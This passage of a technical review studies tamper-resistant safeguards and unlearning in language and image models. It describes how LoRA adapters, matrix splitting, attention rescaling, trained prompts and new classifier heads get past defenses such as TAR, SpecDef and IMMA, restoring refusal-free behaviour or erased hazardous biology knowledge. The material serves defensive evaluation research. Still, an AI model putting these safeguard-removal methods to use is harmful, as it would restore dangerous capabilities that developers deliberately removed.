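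The first part is a proof that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. It assumes that the inputs have a maximum size and that the nonlinear functions between layers do not amplify differences or bend too sharply. Under these assumptions, the data and the nonlinear functions can contribute only a limited amount of curvature, so any more must come from large weights. Standard language models roughly satisfy the assumptions because token vectors have a fixed size and common activation functions have bounded slopes.

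But a developer may not need unlimited curvature, and there are other ways to obstruct training. The paper's measurements show that RMU, RepNoise, TAR and the other defenses it examined do not rely on large singular values, since the average singular value in each layer did not differ much from the undefended model's. Layer injection would not help against these defenses, although a different learning rate or the mild version of SpecDef defeated most of them. The theorem also does not apply to data filtering or to self-destruction defenses such as SEAM and CTRAP.

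The second part, splitting the matrices, guarantees smaller singular values but not lower curvature. Suppose W′ is 1,000,000 and C is 0.000001. After the split, three factors of 100 still amplify the signal a million times before it reaches C, so the loss is as steep with respect to C as before. To avoid this, the user would have to merge C with another matrix or hold it fixed during training. The evidence that layer injection makes a defended model trainable therefore comes as much from the experiments as from the theorem.

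### Rescaling attention weights

Users can also change how a model trains without adding layers. In an attention layer, one weight matrix turns each token's hidden state into a query and another turns it into a key. The dot product of one token's query and another token's key determines how much information the first token draws from the second. Multiplying all the query weights by a constant c and dividing all the key weights by c leaves every dot product unchanged.

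A query of 2 and a key of 3 give a score of 6. Multiplying the query weights by c = 10 and dividing the key weights by c changes these values to 20 and 0.3, and the score is still 6. Adding 0.1 to the key raises the original score to 6.2 but the rescaled score to 8, ten times the increase. In plain gradient descent, the gradient for the key weights is also ten times larger after rescaling, so each step on them changes the score a hundred times as much, while each step on the query weights changes it a hundredth as much. Rescaling thus works like giving the two matrices different learning rates.

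Li and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, with two defenses, IMMA and CLAMP, meant to stop it from relearning the styles of five artists. The attacker trained a small LoRA adapter on 20 images in one artist's style. The protection score is the percentage by which the defended model's similarity to that style is lower than the undefended model's after the same training, so zero means no protection.

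Li and colleagues multiplied the query and output weights by 10 and divided the key and value weights by 10. Protection fell for all ten combinations of defense and artist, to between 2 and 17. For the painter Thomas Kinkade, it fell from 18.4 to 4.8 with IMMA and from 30.5 to 7.0 with CLAMP. The undefended model learned the styles slightly less well after rescaling, so the change weakened the defenses specifically rather than improving training in general. However, raising the learning rate tenfold without rescaling reduced protection further in seven of the ten cases.

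In a second test, from their later paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues compared two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They rescaled the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly. They then trained all the weights of both models on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and kept another 100 for testing. The figures are medians or averages over three runs.

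| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage. But the results do not establish Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artifact of how the weights represent the model. On the test questions, the faster filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by six points. With only 100 questions, that gap could be due to chance, but the experiment can't show that it has closed. Rosati and colleagues also never applied the faster rescaling to the unfiltered model, which might then have pulled ahead again. Their training lasted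 only 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to much longer fine-tuning.

The slowed model supports a narrower conclusion, that slow recovery is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. This model had seen the hazardous material during its original training, and rescaling did not change any of its outputs, yet it then learned more slowly than the filtered model.

Fast recovery is just as hard to interpret, as the BERT-Tiny experiment by Rosati and colleagues shows. They scrubbed the model of its ability to tell world news from business news. In one run, the scrubbed model needed 280 steps to relearn the distinction. Rescaling its weights left its outputs and hidden states unchanged but reduced this to 25 steps.

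Rescaling cannot have put any knowledge back, so the difference is only in training speed. A comparison model with ordinary language pre-training but no training on the news task learned the distinction in about 75 steps, faster than the scrubbed model's average of 252. General language ability was apparently enough to learn it quickly, just as the two-weight network could learn its task in one step with no surviving knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the comparison model was also poor at the news categories the scrubbed model had kept, and nobody rescaled it to see how fast it could learn.

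### How defenders respond

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense, from security, where someone is, and they do not present SpecDef as protection against a determined attacker. Many people who fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose weaken its safeguards by accident, and they have no reason to split matrices first. In these cases, a defense that makes training fail is useful even if an expert could remove it. Combining defenses may also make attacks harder. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a model already defended with TAR, it blocked harmful fine-tuning at lower multipliers.

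SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a drawback when the goal is to prevent accidental misuse. People often download open weights to adapt them. Rosati and colleagues suggest limiting the high curvature to particular kinds of data. *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, July 2026) takes up this idea, with guarantees that depend on specified assumptions about the attack. If the method creates curvature through large singular values, a user could split the affected matrices too.

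Gradient Immunity instead assumes that users cannot easily remove its protective layer. The layer-injection theorem does not cover that layer, which multiplies the hidden state by itself and so has no fixed limit on how much it amplifies differences. A more basic problem is that the defense's two modules together return almost exactly the hidden state they receive. A function that returns its input has a slope of 1, so by the chain rule an ordinary gradient would pass through the pair unchanged, except when the first layer turns the hidden state into exactly zero. Huang and colleagues report that this practically never happens in their setup.

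In practice, the threshold rule is what blocks the gradient, and it is an instruction for the training software, not a property of the model's outputs. Users who write their own training code could leave it out, unless the provider can somehow force them to run it.

Huang and colleagues discuss merging the protective layer with neighboring computations only in theory. In their main experiments, they leave the layer in place and train only the last five ordinary layers. For two of the three datasets, the attacker used the same 100 harmful examples the developer used to build the defense.

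The defense is also limited in how many harmful examples it can handle. The developer needs directions that none of these examples' hidden states contain, and exact ones exist for only tens of examples. Approximate directions allow more examples but also block some harmless data. On the hardest dataset, the threshold that blocked every harmful reference example let through only 79% of harmless examples for one model and 69% for the other. Any harmful example that the threshold misses can still train the layers below, and enough of these updates change the hidden states until the threshold no longer blocks the other harmful examples.

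## Adapters and trained prompts on frozen weights

A user who splits or rescales a model's matrices to prepare it for training still trains the model's own weights. Training an adapter instead leaves those weights frozen and takes much less memory than full fine-tuning, so a developer who releases open weights should expect many people to customize them this way, with or without bad intent.

### What the user adds

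LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

```
output  =  (W + B·A)·h

W:  4,096 × 4,096     16,777,216 weights, frozen
B:  4,096 × 8             32,768 weights, trained
A:  8 × 4,096             32,768 weights, trained
```

The adapter has 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W. The dimension that B and A share, 8 in this example, is the rank, and it limits the change in W to eight independent directions. B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's outputs until training begins. After training, the user can add B·A to W permanently, which gives a model of the original size and shape.

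A bottleneck adapter is a tiny network inserted between two existing layers. It shrinks the hidden state, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result again and adds it to the original:

```
new h  =  h + U·f(D·h)
```

If D shrinks 4,096 numbers to 64 and U expands them again, the adapter has 524,288 weights. Because of the nonlinear function, the user can't merge these weights into a neighboring matrix.

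To train a prompt, the user places extra vectors in front of the vectors for the words of the question and adjusts them by gradient descent, leaving every layer of the model unchanged. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each make 81,920 trained numbers. The vectors don't have to correspond to real words, so they can put the model into states that no typed prompt would produce.

A side network runs next to the frozen model. At each level it takes in the frozen model's hidden state h_k together with its own previous state, and its last state gives the answer:

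```
s_k  =  g_k(s_(k−1), h_k)
```

This amounts to a large readout that draws on several layers. If the user instead feeds its output back into the frozen model, it works like an adapter.

### Which layers the gradient must cross

An adapter's gradient has to come back through all the layers above it. For LoRA, let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use to update W. The adapter's gradients are

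```
gradient for B  =  G·Aᵀ
gradient for A  =  Bᵀ·G
```

If a defense makes G almost zero, the adapter on that matrix hardly learns, and if it makes G enormous, the adapter's gradient is likely to be enormous too. A side network that only reads hidden states avoids both problems because training it does not backpropagate error through the frozen model.

A small example shows why position matters. Suppose layer 1 multiplies its input x, which is −1 or 1, by 1, and a defended layer 2 multiplies the result by 0. The correct answer is x. The original weights stay frozen. The LoRA adapters start with b = 0 and some nonzero a, the side network's weight s starts at 0, and a number p added to the input represents the trained prompt.

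| New part | Output | First gradient | Can it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on layer 1 | 0·(1 + ba)·x | 0 | no |
| Trained prompt | 0·(x + p) | 0 | no |
| LoRA on layer 2 | (0 + ba)·x | −a, for b | yes |
| Side network reading layer 1 | s·x | −1, for s | yes |
| Side network reading layer 2 | s·0 | 0 | no |

An adapter attached directly to the blocked layer gets around the block, while one attached below it does not. The side network also gets around the block if it reads a hidden state from before it, but it must then perform the computation of whatever layers it bypasses. Real defenses rarely multiply anything by exactly zero, but a user faces the same choice of where to attach the new part.

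A search found no published test of a side network on a defended model. Neither TAR's test attacks nor Hossain and colleagues' nine attacks include one. The outcome for TAR is hard to predict. Before the adversarial training, Tamirisa and colleagues apply a safeguard called Random Mapping, which pushes every layer's hidden states for hazardous text toward random vectors, with one fixed vector for each token. If the mapping were perfect, a hidden state would identify its token but contain no information about the surrounding text. A side network would avoid TAR's obstacles to training, but the hidden states might give it little more information than the words of the question.

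### TAR's record against LoRA

For TAR's biosecurity model, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attackers that each changed every weight. In the final version of their paper, they tested the model against 26 attackers, two of which used LoRA. The average biology score after the attacks was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU.

The average is a poor measure of robustness to adapter attacks. If both LoRA attacks had restored the score to the undefended model's 70.5%, the average would have risen by only about three points. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge "varying robustness" to adapter attacks and attribute this to the choice of simulated attackers.

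They have some evidence for this. An earlier version of TAR failed against an attack that combined training on biology text with training on harmless text, which raised the score to 58.7%. After they added a short version of this attack to the simulation, the score under the full-length attack was 29.7%. They expect that future work could fix the remaining weaknesses just as easily. This may be right for LoRA, although they did not train against LoRA attacks.

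Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the comparison with two attacks that differed only in whether they trained all the weights or a LoRA adapter. The LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard. Qi, Wei and colleagues note that the TAR paper had already reported this result but did not stress it in its security claims. They argue that if attackers may use LoRA, one successful LoRA attack could count as a security failure, regardless of the average over other attacks.

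Qi and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the smaller change does more damage to the defense. They found that full fine-tuning of the TAR model produces extremely large gradients in the first few steps, and they suspect that the resulting updates break the model before it can learn. When they made the early steps smaller, most of the disruption went away and full fine-tuning succeeded consistently.

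LoRA may change the model only slightly at first, even without any such adjustment. If the optimizer changes each trained number by 0.001 in the first step, full fine-tuning changes a weight w by 0.001. With LoRA, the effective weight is w + ba, where b starts at 0 and a might be 0.01, so the same step changes the effective weight by only 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. This is a guess from the arithmetic, not a finding of either team.

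The outcome of an attack also depends on the random order of the training data. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original full fine-tuning attacks five times each, shuffling the data differently each time. The TAR paper's reported scores fell within the range of these runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a software bug had made their test runs reuse data orders from the defense's training. After they fixed it, five repeats of a 1,000-step attack behaved similarly for about 500 steps and then varied much more.

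Zhang's MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), examined the TAR defense under both full fine-tuning and adapters. TAR made tampering harder than on a model without safeguards, but whether the same attack succeeded could depend on the initialization. LoRA initializes its A matrix with random numbers, a source of randomness that full fine-tuning lacks.

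A user can run an attack several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An average score over random seeds therefore understates the risk, and evaluators should also report the best run.

A model that recovers its biology score may still be poor at other tasks. Qi and colleagues found that TAR had lowered Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.4% to 4.8% before any attack. An adapter that restores multiple-choice biology answers could leave most of this damage in place.

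### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

TAR's weakness against LoRA could be peculiar to that defense. Hossain and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on all 21 models in TamperBench. For each pair of model and attack, they searched through 40 training configurations, again allowing a loss of at most a tenth in general knowledge. The mean harmfulness score was 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA.

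The limit on lost ability matters for this comparison because, without it, using full fine-tuning to search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

Smaller experiments suggest that LoRA also works on larger models. Llama-3-70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Adapters trained on harmless data also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability.

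These experiments measure refusal, which is easier to remove than missing knowledge is to restore, because the adapter only has to change whether the model responds. If unlearning or data filtering has removed the knowledge, the adapter has to learn the facts from its training data, and with few trained weights it might do worse than full fine-tuning. The near-tie in TamperBench therefore doesn't show how the two methods compare on models with missing knowledge.

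### SpecDef against LoRA

LoRA failed against one strong defense, SpecDef, which uses stretched matrices and compensating layers. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a language model with 20 billion parameters and trained LoRA adapters at three learning rates.

| Multiplier | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SpecDef | 60% passed after 580 steps | 60% passed after 236 steps | 60% passed after 193 steps |
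| 1,000 | some runs diverged | some runs diverged | all runs diverged |
| 10,000 | all runs diverged | all runs diverged | all runs diverged |

At a multiplier of 10,000, every run had diverged by the first check, after ten steps. At 1,000, the defense was unreliable and sometimes helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the runs ended after 16 steps on average with a mean score of 67% on the harmful task, whereas the undefended model needed 580 steps to pass 60%.

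Training an adapter on one of the added layers diverges for the same reason as full fine-tuning, because even a tiny change to such a layer alters the output enormously. An adapter elsewhere in the model should avoid this problem. As long as the stretched matrix and its added layer stay frozen, together they compute what the original matrix computed, so the loss depends on the adapter's weights just as it would in the undefended model, apart from rounding errors. The same holds for a trained prompt and for a side network that reads hidden states outside the pair. This follows from the algebra and still needs to be tested, but it means that the 20-billion-parameter result does not show that SpecDef stops every kind of adapter.

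### Trained prompts on unlearned models

A trained prompt relies on what the frozen layers can already do, so it is a natural test of whether an unlearned model still has its knowledge. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn et al., 2024) used this approach to recover supposedly deleted information from several unlearned language models, optimizing the input vectors and leaving the weights unchanged.

Even a prompt change that involves no training can expose knowledge that a standard test misses. When Qi and colleagues put the WMDP biology questions to the first public version of TAR in Llama-3's usual chat format, the model mostly replied in free text, so they had GPT-4o or human readers identify the option it chose. The model scored above 45%, compared with about 25% under the standard procedure. Training a prompt can search a far wider range of inputs than changing the format does.

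The weakness came from biology text mistakenly included in the data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities, not from a basic flaw in the method. The retrained version of TAR did not have this weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

Later work has included these attacks in larger test suites. According to a summary from MATS, a research training program in AI safety, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried five attacks on the inputs and six on the hidden states or weights of models with removed capabilities. The success of the attacks on hidden states or weights gave conservative estimates of how well new input attacks would work. Developers could use such tests before release to judge what an unknown prompt might bring out. Fine-tuning undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

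The results for refusal are less striking. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack on input vectors, which raised harmfulness only mildly in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while LoRA worked well on the same models. A trained prompt's weak effect is poor evidence that a model is safe, because the prompt may be the wrong method or the search may have stopped too early.

A trained prompt's success can also mislead, because training that rewards the correct answer to a particular question can encode that answer in the prompt, even though the prompt has far fewer trained parameters than most adapters.

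### Erased concepts in image models

Developers of image generators face a similar problem when they try to remove an artist's style or a type of content. One method, ESD, alters the weights of Stable Diffusion so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Rosati and colleagues used LoRA to bring back nudity in a model from which it had been erased, and counted detections in 205 images.

| Model | Detections | Images with a detection |
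|---|---|---|
| Original | 346 | 205 |
| Erased with ESD | 59 | 32 |
| Erased, then LoRA | 311 | 119 |
| Protected with IMMA, then LoRA | 128 | 62 |
| Protected with SpecDef, then LoRA | 0 | 0 |

LoRA restored 90% of the original number of detections, though in far fewer images. IMMA, a defense against this kind of retraining, prevented most of the recovery but still left about twice as many detections as the erased model had before the attack. SpecDef left no detections, compared with the erased model's 59, which suggests that training destroyed the model's ability to draw. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a success for the defense.

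MemoRa, from *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), also uses a LoRA adapter to recover erased concepts from a few example images. Recovery was quick for some erasure methods, which the paper calls short-term forgetting, and much harder for others, which it calls long-term forgetting. The difference may reflect how much of the concept each method removed, or only how well the altered weights can be trained. As with biology questions, the images may also have taught the adapter some of what it appeared to recover.

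### Defenses that simulate an adapter

TAR simulated full fine-tuning, but LoRA got past the defense. An obvious response is to simulate adapters instead, as IMMA (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) does for image generators. It alternates between training the model on an unwanted concept, as an attacker would, and changing the underlying weights so that this training works badly.

The protection weakens when the real attacker trains differently. In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, raising the adapter's learning rate tenfold usually weakened IMMA and CLAMP more than rescaling the attention weights did. The attacker with the higher learning rate used the same type of adapter and the same images, and changed only that setting. More training also helps the attacker. Rosati and colleagues found that LoRA brought back Van Gogh's style in an IMMA-protected model within ten passes over the training images.

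AntiDote, a defense for language models, uses a second network that takes the model's hidden states as input and produces LoRA adapters designed to make the model comply with harmful requests. The model learns to stay safe with those adapters attached, and the two networks improve against each other. The developer can try many adapters this way without running a full fine-tuning attack for each one.

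AntiDote still depends on how closely the generated adapters resemble those that users will train. Gradient descent on a large harmful dataset may find LoRA weights that the second network would never produce. A bottleneck adapter adds a nonlinear function, which no LoRA patch can reproduce exactly, and a side network adds nothing to the frozen matrices. AntiDote might still resist some of these attacks, but success against generated LoRA patches would not show that it does.

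Hossain and colleagues measured how well protection carries over from a weak LoRA attack to a strong one. Their weak attack lasted at most 64 steps and used data with 2% harmful examples. They adjusted the settings of two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, to resist the weak attack, then searched again for the best attack on each resulting model.

Against the weak attack, the adjusted Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The adjusted TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama-3-8B. These gains could help people whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, with or without the adjusted settings.

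## New classifiers on the frozen features of image models

A readout needs no gradient from the defended layers, unlike an adapter or a trained prompt. Readouts are simplest to study in image classifiers, because a new head can restore everything such a classifier does.

In an early demonstration on text, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. They also wanted to remove from its hidden states any information about whether the author wrote in African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a stand-in for race. An encoder turned each tweet into a hidden state, from which one classifier predicted the sentiment and another, called the adversary, predicted the dialect.

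```
adversary minimizes:  L_dialect
encoder minimizes:    L_sentiment − L_dialect
```

The encoder thus learned to make the adversary fail. After 50 passes over the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used to train the encoder. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, a new classifier reached 64.5%, so the adversarial training had removed some of the information.

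The gap probably arose because the encoder only had to defeat the adversary it was training against, which kept changing along with it. The new classifier could train for as long as necessary on fixed hidden states. Look-ahead defenses such as TAR have a similar weakness. Training the encoder against five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy only to 54.8%.

These margins are small, and a follow-up co-written by Elazar found some of them fragile. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiments on age and gender, but not on dialect. On the adversarially trained network, a new classifier predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy for new authors from the same collection of tweets, but only 50.7% on tweets from another source. Even without an adversary, accuracy on age fell from 68% on tweets to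 51% on hotel reviews. The classifiers had mostly learned patterns specific to one collection, so anyone who claims to have recovered something with a readout should test it on data collected separately.

### Fitting a linear probe

Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier had a hidden layer of its own. A linear probe has none. To fit one, the user runs labeled examples through the frozen model, stores the hidden state h for each, and trains a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for every class k:

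```
score:        z_k = w_k·h + b_k
probability:  p_k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)
loss:         average of −log(probability of the correct class)
```

Most of the experiments below use ResNet-18, whose last hidden state has 512 numbers, so a ten-class probe on it has 5,130 trained parameters.

Fitting these numbers is a convex problem, so the loss has no valleys above its lowest level where training could get stuck. The problem is convex because the hidden states are fixed, which makes each score a linear function of the trained numbers, and the loss is a convex function of the scores. The two-weight network from earlier, with loss ½·(ab − 1)², shows what freezing changes. If both weights are free, training can get stuck at (0, 0). If a is frozen at 0.5, the loss is a parabola in b with its lowest point at b = 2. If a is frozen at 0, the loss is still convex, but it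 is ½ for every b. Convexity therefore lets the user find the best probe for the frozen features, though that probe may be useless.

The gradients are equally simple. With t_k equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others,

```
dLoss/dw_k  =  average of (p_k − t_k)·h
dLoss/db_k  =  average of (p_k − t_k)
```

Neither contains a derivative of any layer in the defended network, so obstacles to training that network don't apply to training the probe. The user could delete the network and fit the probe on the stored vectors alone. Badly scaled hidden states could slow gradient descent on the probe, but the user can rescale them first.

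### Hiding a class with a single number

Class unlearning aims to make a trained classifier stop recognizing one class, such as one person's face, while still recognizing the rest. The usual measures are accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, which should be near zero, and accuracy on test images of the retained classes, which should stay high.

A change to the head alone can achieve both. Suppose the last hidden state of the earlier cat-and-dog network is a single number, 2 for cat pictures and −2 for dog pictures, and the developer lowers the cat bias by 10:

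```
                            cat picture (h = 2)    dog picture (h = −2)
original head
  cat score =  h                  2                     −2
  dog score = −h                 −2                      2
  answer                         cat                    dog

cat bias lowered by 10
  cat score =  h − 10            −8                    −12
  dog score = −h                 −2                      2
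  answer                         dog                    dog
```

Accuracy is now 0% on cats and 100% on dogs, although the hidden states have not changed. To undo this, a user discards the head and starts a new one with all weights and biases at zero. Both classes then have probability 0.5 on every picture. With one cat and one dog as training data, the gradient for the cat weight is

```
½·[(0.5 − 1)·2 + (0.5 − 0)·(−2)]  =  −1
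```

The gradient for the dog weight is 1, and the gradients for the two biases are zero. One step with learning rate 1 gives a cat score of h and a dog score of −h, the same scores as the original head.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, applied the same trick to real classifiers, with excellent results by the standard measures of unlearning. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting 15 from one bias lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.2% to 0%. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 95.5% to 96.1%, since the network could no longer mistake their images for the forgotten class. The change took 0.018 seconds, compared with 33 minutes to retrain the network without the class.

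Ordinary unlearning methods can also push a network toward this shortcut. If training includes no images of class k, t_k is always 0, so the gradient for b_k is p_k, which is positive, and every step lowers the bias. Zheng and colleagues observed this both when they fine-tuned a network on the retained classes and when they trained a new one on them. The bias may not explain most of the forgetting in those networks, because the weight vectors change too.

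Anyone who inspects the head can also see from a very low bias which class the developer tried to remove. Zheng and colleagues propose two methods that keep the bias closer to normal and still reach 0% accuracy on the forgotten class. But these methods train only the head, so the network's hidden states don't change, and a new head should work on them as well as before.

### How the head and the features come apart

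Most unlearning methods train the whole network, so their effect on the features is less obvious. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* by freezing each unlearned network and fitting a linear probe on images of all the classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives test accuracy on the forgotten class in percent, averaged over runs in which each CIFAR-10 class was forgotten in turn.

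| Method | How it unlearns | Network's own head | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SalUn | trains on wrong labels, changing only the most relevant weights | 0.0 | 92.6 |
| Random-label | trains on wrong labels | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| UNSIR | trains on damaging noise, then repairs the other classes | 0.5 | 85.3 |
| SCRUB | pushes predictions on the class away from the original ones | 0.0 | 74.8 |
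| NegGrad+ | raises the loss on the class and lowers it on the others | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| SVD | suppresses feature directions linked to the class | 0.0 | 61.8 |

After SalUn or Random-label, the new head was almost as accurate as without unlearning. The lower figures are harder to interpret because a probe also scored 77% on networks retrained without the class.

To find out what had changed, Gao and colleagues used a pattern called neural collapse. In a classifier trained until it makes almost no errors, the hidden states of each class cluster tightly around their average, the class mean. The head's weight vector for that class points toward the class mean, measured from the average of all the class means. After unlearning, the retained classes still fitted this pattern. The forgotten class still formed a cluster, but the head's weight vector for that class no longer pointed toward the cluster.

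They also proved that this solution is expected in an idealized case. If neural collapse is perfect, the features stay fixed, and the developer raises the loss on one class, then the best weight vector for that class points directly away from the class mean, while the other weight vectors tilt toward that mean. The head then never classifies images of the forgotten class correctly.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that changing the head is enough by applying the six methods in the table to the head only. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was at most 0.01% every time, and accuracy on the retained classes stayed between 93% and 94.5%. The features were unchanged, and a probe on them scores 94%. In a run of Random-label that trained the whole network, the head's accuracy on the forgotten class dropped to zero within the first few updates, while the probe's accuracy barely changed throughout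 the run.

### A head made from class means

If hidden states cluster by class, a user can make a working head without gradient training. The class-mean head needs only averages:

```
m_k  =  average hidden state of class k
m    =  average of all the m_k
w_k  =  (m_k − m) / (length of m_k − m)
```

For the cat-and-dog network, the class means are 2 and −2 and their average is 0, so the weights are 1 and −1, which gives the original head again.

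A closely related rule assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. Gao and colleagues used this rule to recognize 93.7% of the forgotten images after SalUn and 80.3% after Random-label. The rule cannot overfit the way a large trained readout can, but it still needs labeled images of the forgotten class.

Gao and colleagues also used the class-mean head for unlearning. They rebuild the head from the current class means before each pass over the data, hold it fixed during the pass, and train the layers below it to forget. Because each class's weight vector is rebuilt from that class's mean, the network can't score zero on a class merely by rotating the vector away from the class's features.

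The class-mean head made forgetting much harder. After random-label unlearning with this head, the network still recognized 81% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, and a new probe recognized 86%. UNSIR did far better, with the network's own head recognizing 13% and a new probe 31%, compared with 85% for ordinary UNSIR. Accuracy on the retained classes stayed at 92%. For NegGrad+, the probe's accuracy hardly changed. The class-mean head prevents one way that unlearning can falsely appear to succeed, but the result still depends on what the unlearning method does to the features.

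### Holding the head fixed

Another way to make a network forget in its features is to freeze the original head and train only the layers below it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this to test their unlearning method, DELETE, in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*.

DELETE trains the network on images of the forgotten class. The targets are the original network's predictions, with the forgotten class's probability set to zero and the rest scaled up to sum to one. If the original network gave a cat picture probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for bird, the new targets are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. These targets still reflect that a cat looks more like a dog than like a bird. The developer needs no images of the retained classes.

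With the head frozen, DELETE lowered accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 97% to 0% and kept accuracy on the other classes at 95.4%. After the competing method Boundary Expand, the model still recognized 69.6% of the forgotten images, and its accuracy on the other classes fell to 39.1%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods like Boundary Expand cause forgetting mainly in the classifier, not in the features.

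The test does establish that DELETE can change the features, because nothing else was free to change. But it doesn't establish that they no longer distinguish the class. Suppose training moves the hidden state for cats from 2 to −4 and leaves dogs at −2. The frozen head calls both of them dogs:

```
                              cat picture (h = −4)    dog picture (h = −2)
frozen head
  cat score =  h                    −4                      −2
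  dog score = −h                     4                       2
  answer                            dog                     dog

new head
  cat score = −h − 3                 1                      −1
  dog score =  h + 3                −1                       1
  answer                            cat                     dog
```

In this example, forgetting has changed the features, but a new head still separates the two animals perfectly. Zhou and colleagues did not fit a new head after their frozen-head test, so that test leaves this possibility open.

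### Recovery without any images

All these new heads need images of the forgotten class, so some of what they recover may come from those images rather than from the network. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) uses no images of any kind. Its method assumes only access to the unlearned network and knowledge of which class is missing.

The method draws random vectors with as many entries as a hidden state and uses the existing head to classify them. For each retained class, it uses the vectors that the head assigns to that class most confidently as training examples. It relabels the vectors with the least confident assignments as the forgotten class. It then trains the head on both sets and leaves the layers below unchanged.

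The low-confidence random vectors lie near the boundaries between retained classes. They don't imitate real images, but real images of a forgotten class also tend to get low confidence. Training on vectors labeled "cat" adds roughly a positive multiple of their average to the cat weight vector. This raises the cat score of a real cat picture, relative to the other scores, if the dot product of the picture's hidden state with that average is positive. For example, if the random vectors average (1, 1), the step helps when the hidden states of real cats average (3, −1), which gives a dot product of 2, and hurts when they average (−3, 1), which gives −2. The argument covers only one step and part of the loss, and checking the condition requires real images, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

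Dehghani and colleagues tested ten unlearning methods. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of them on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, before and after the new training. Bad Teacher makes the network imitate an incompetent model on the forgotten images.

| Method | Forgotten class | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 → 96.2 | 92.4 → 88.2 |
| DELETE | 0.0 → 95.2 | 95.0 → 90.8 |
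| SalUn | 8.4 → 80.9 | 94.2 → 89.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 → 33.2 | 94.3 → 91.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 → 23.1 | 88.6 → 86.3 |

Accuracy on the retained classes is essential here because a head that labels every image "cat" would classify every cat correctly. A loss of four or five points means that the head assigned some images from other classes to the recovered class, but far too few to explain that class's rise from 0% to 95%.

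The DELETE result fits the example in which cats moved to −4. Its features evidently kept the forgotten images together in a region that a new head could separate from the rest. For SCRUB, the recovery was no greater than for a network retrained without the class, so it is not evidence that anything specific to the class survived.

An older attack tested in the same study builds the missing weight vector from the average of five real images. It recovered 76% on DELETE's forgotten class, less than the method that used no images. The five-image attack did better when the networks had to forget several classes at once. After DELETE had removed five of the 100 classes from a network trained on CIFAR-100, the five-image attack recovered 39% and the method without images recovered 0%. With several classes missing, the low-confidence vectors don't indicate which class each should represent.

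Dehghani and colleagues therefore warn that failing to recover a class doesn't prove it was erased. The image-free method recovered little after NegGrad+, while Gao and colleagues' probe, trained on labeled images, recognized 67% of the forgotten class. The two teams trained separate networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to show that a negative result can depend heavily on the readout and its data.

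### Naming a class and having knowledge

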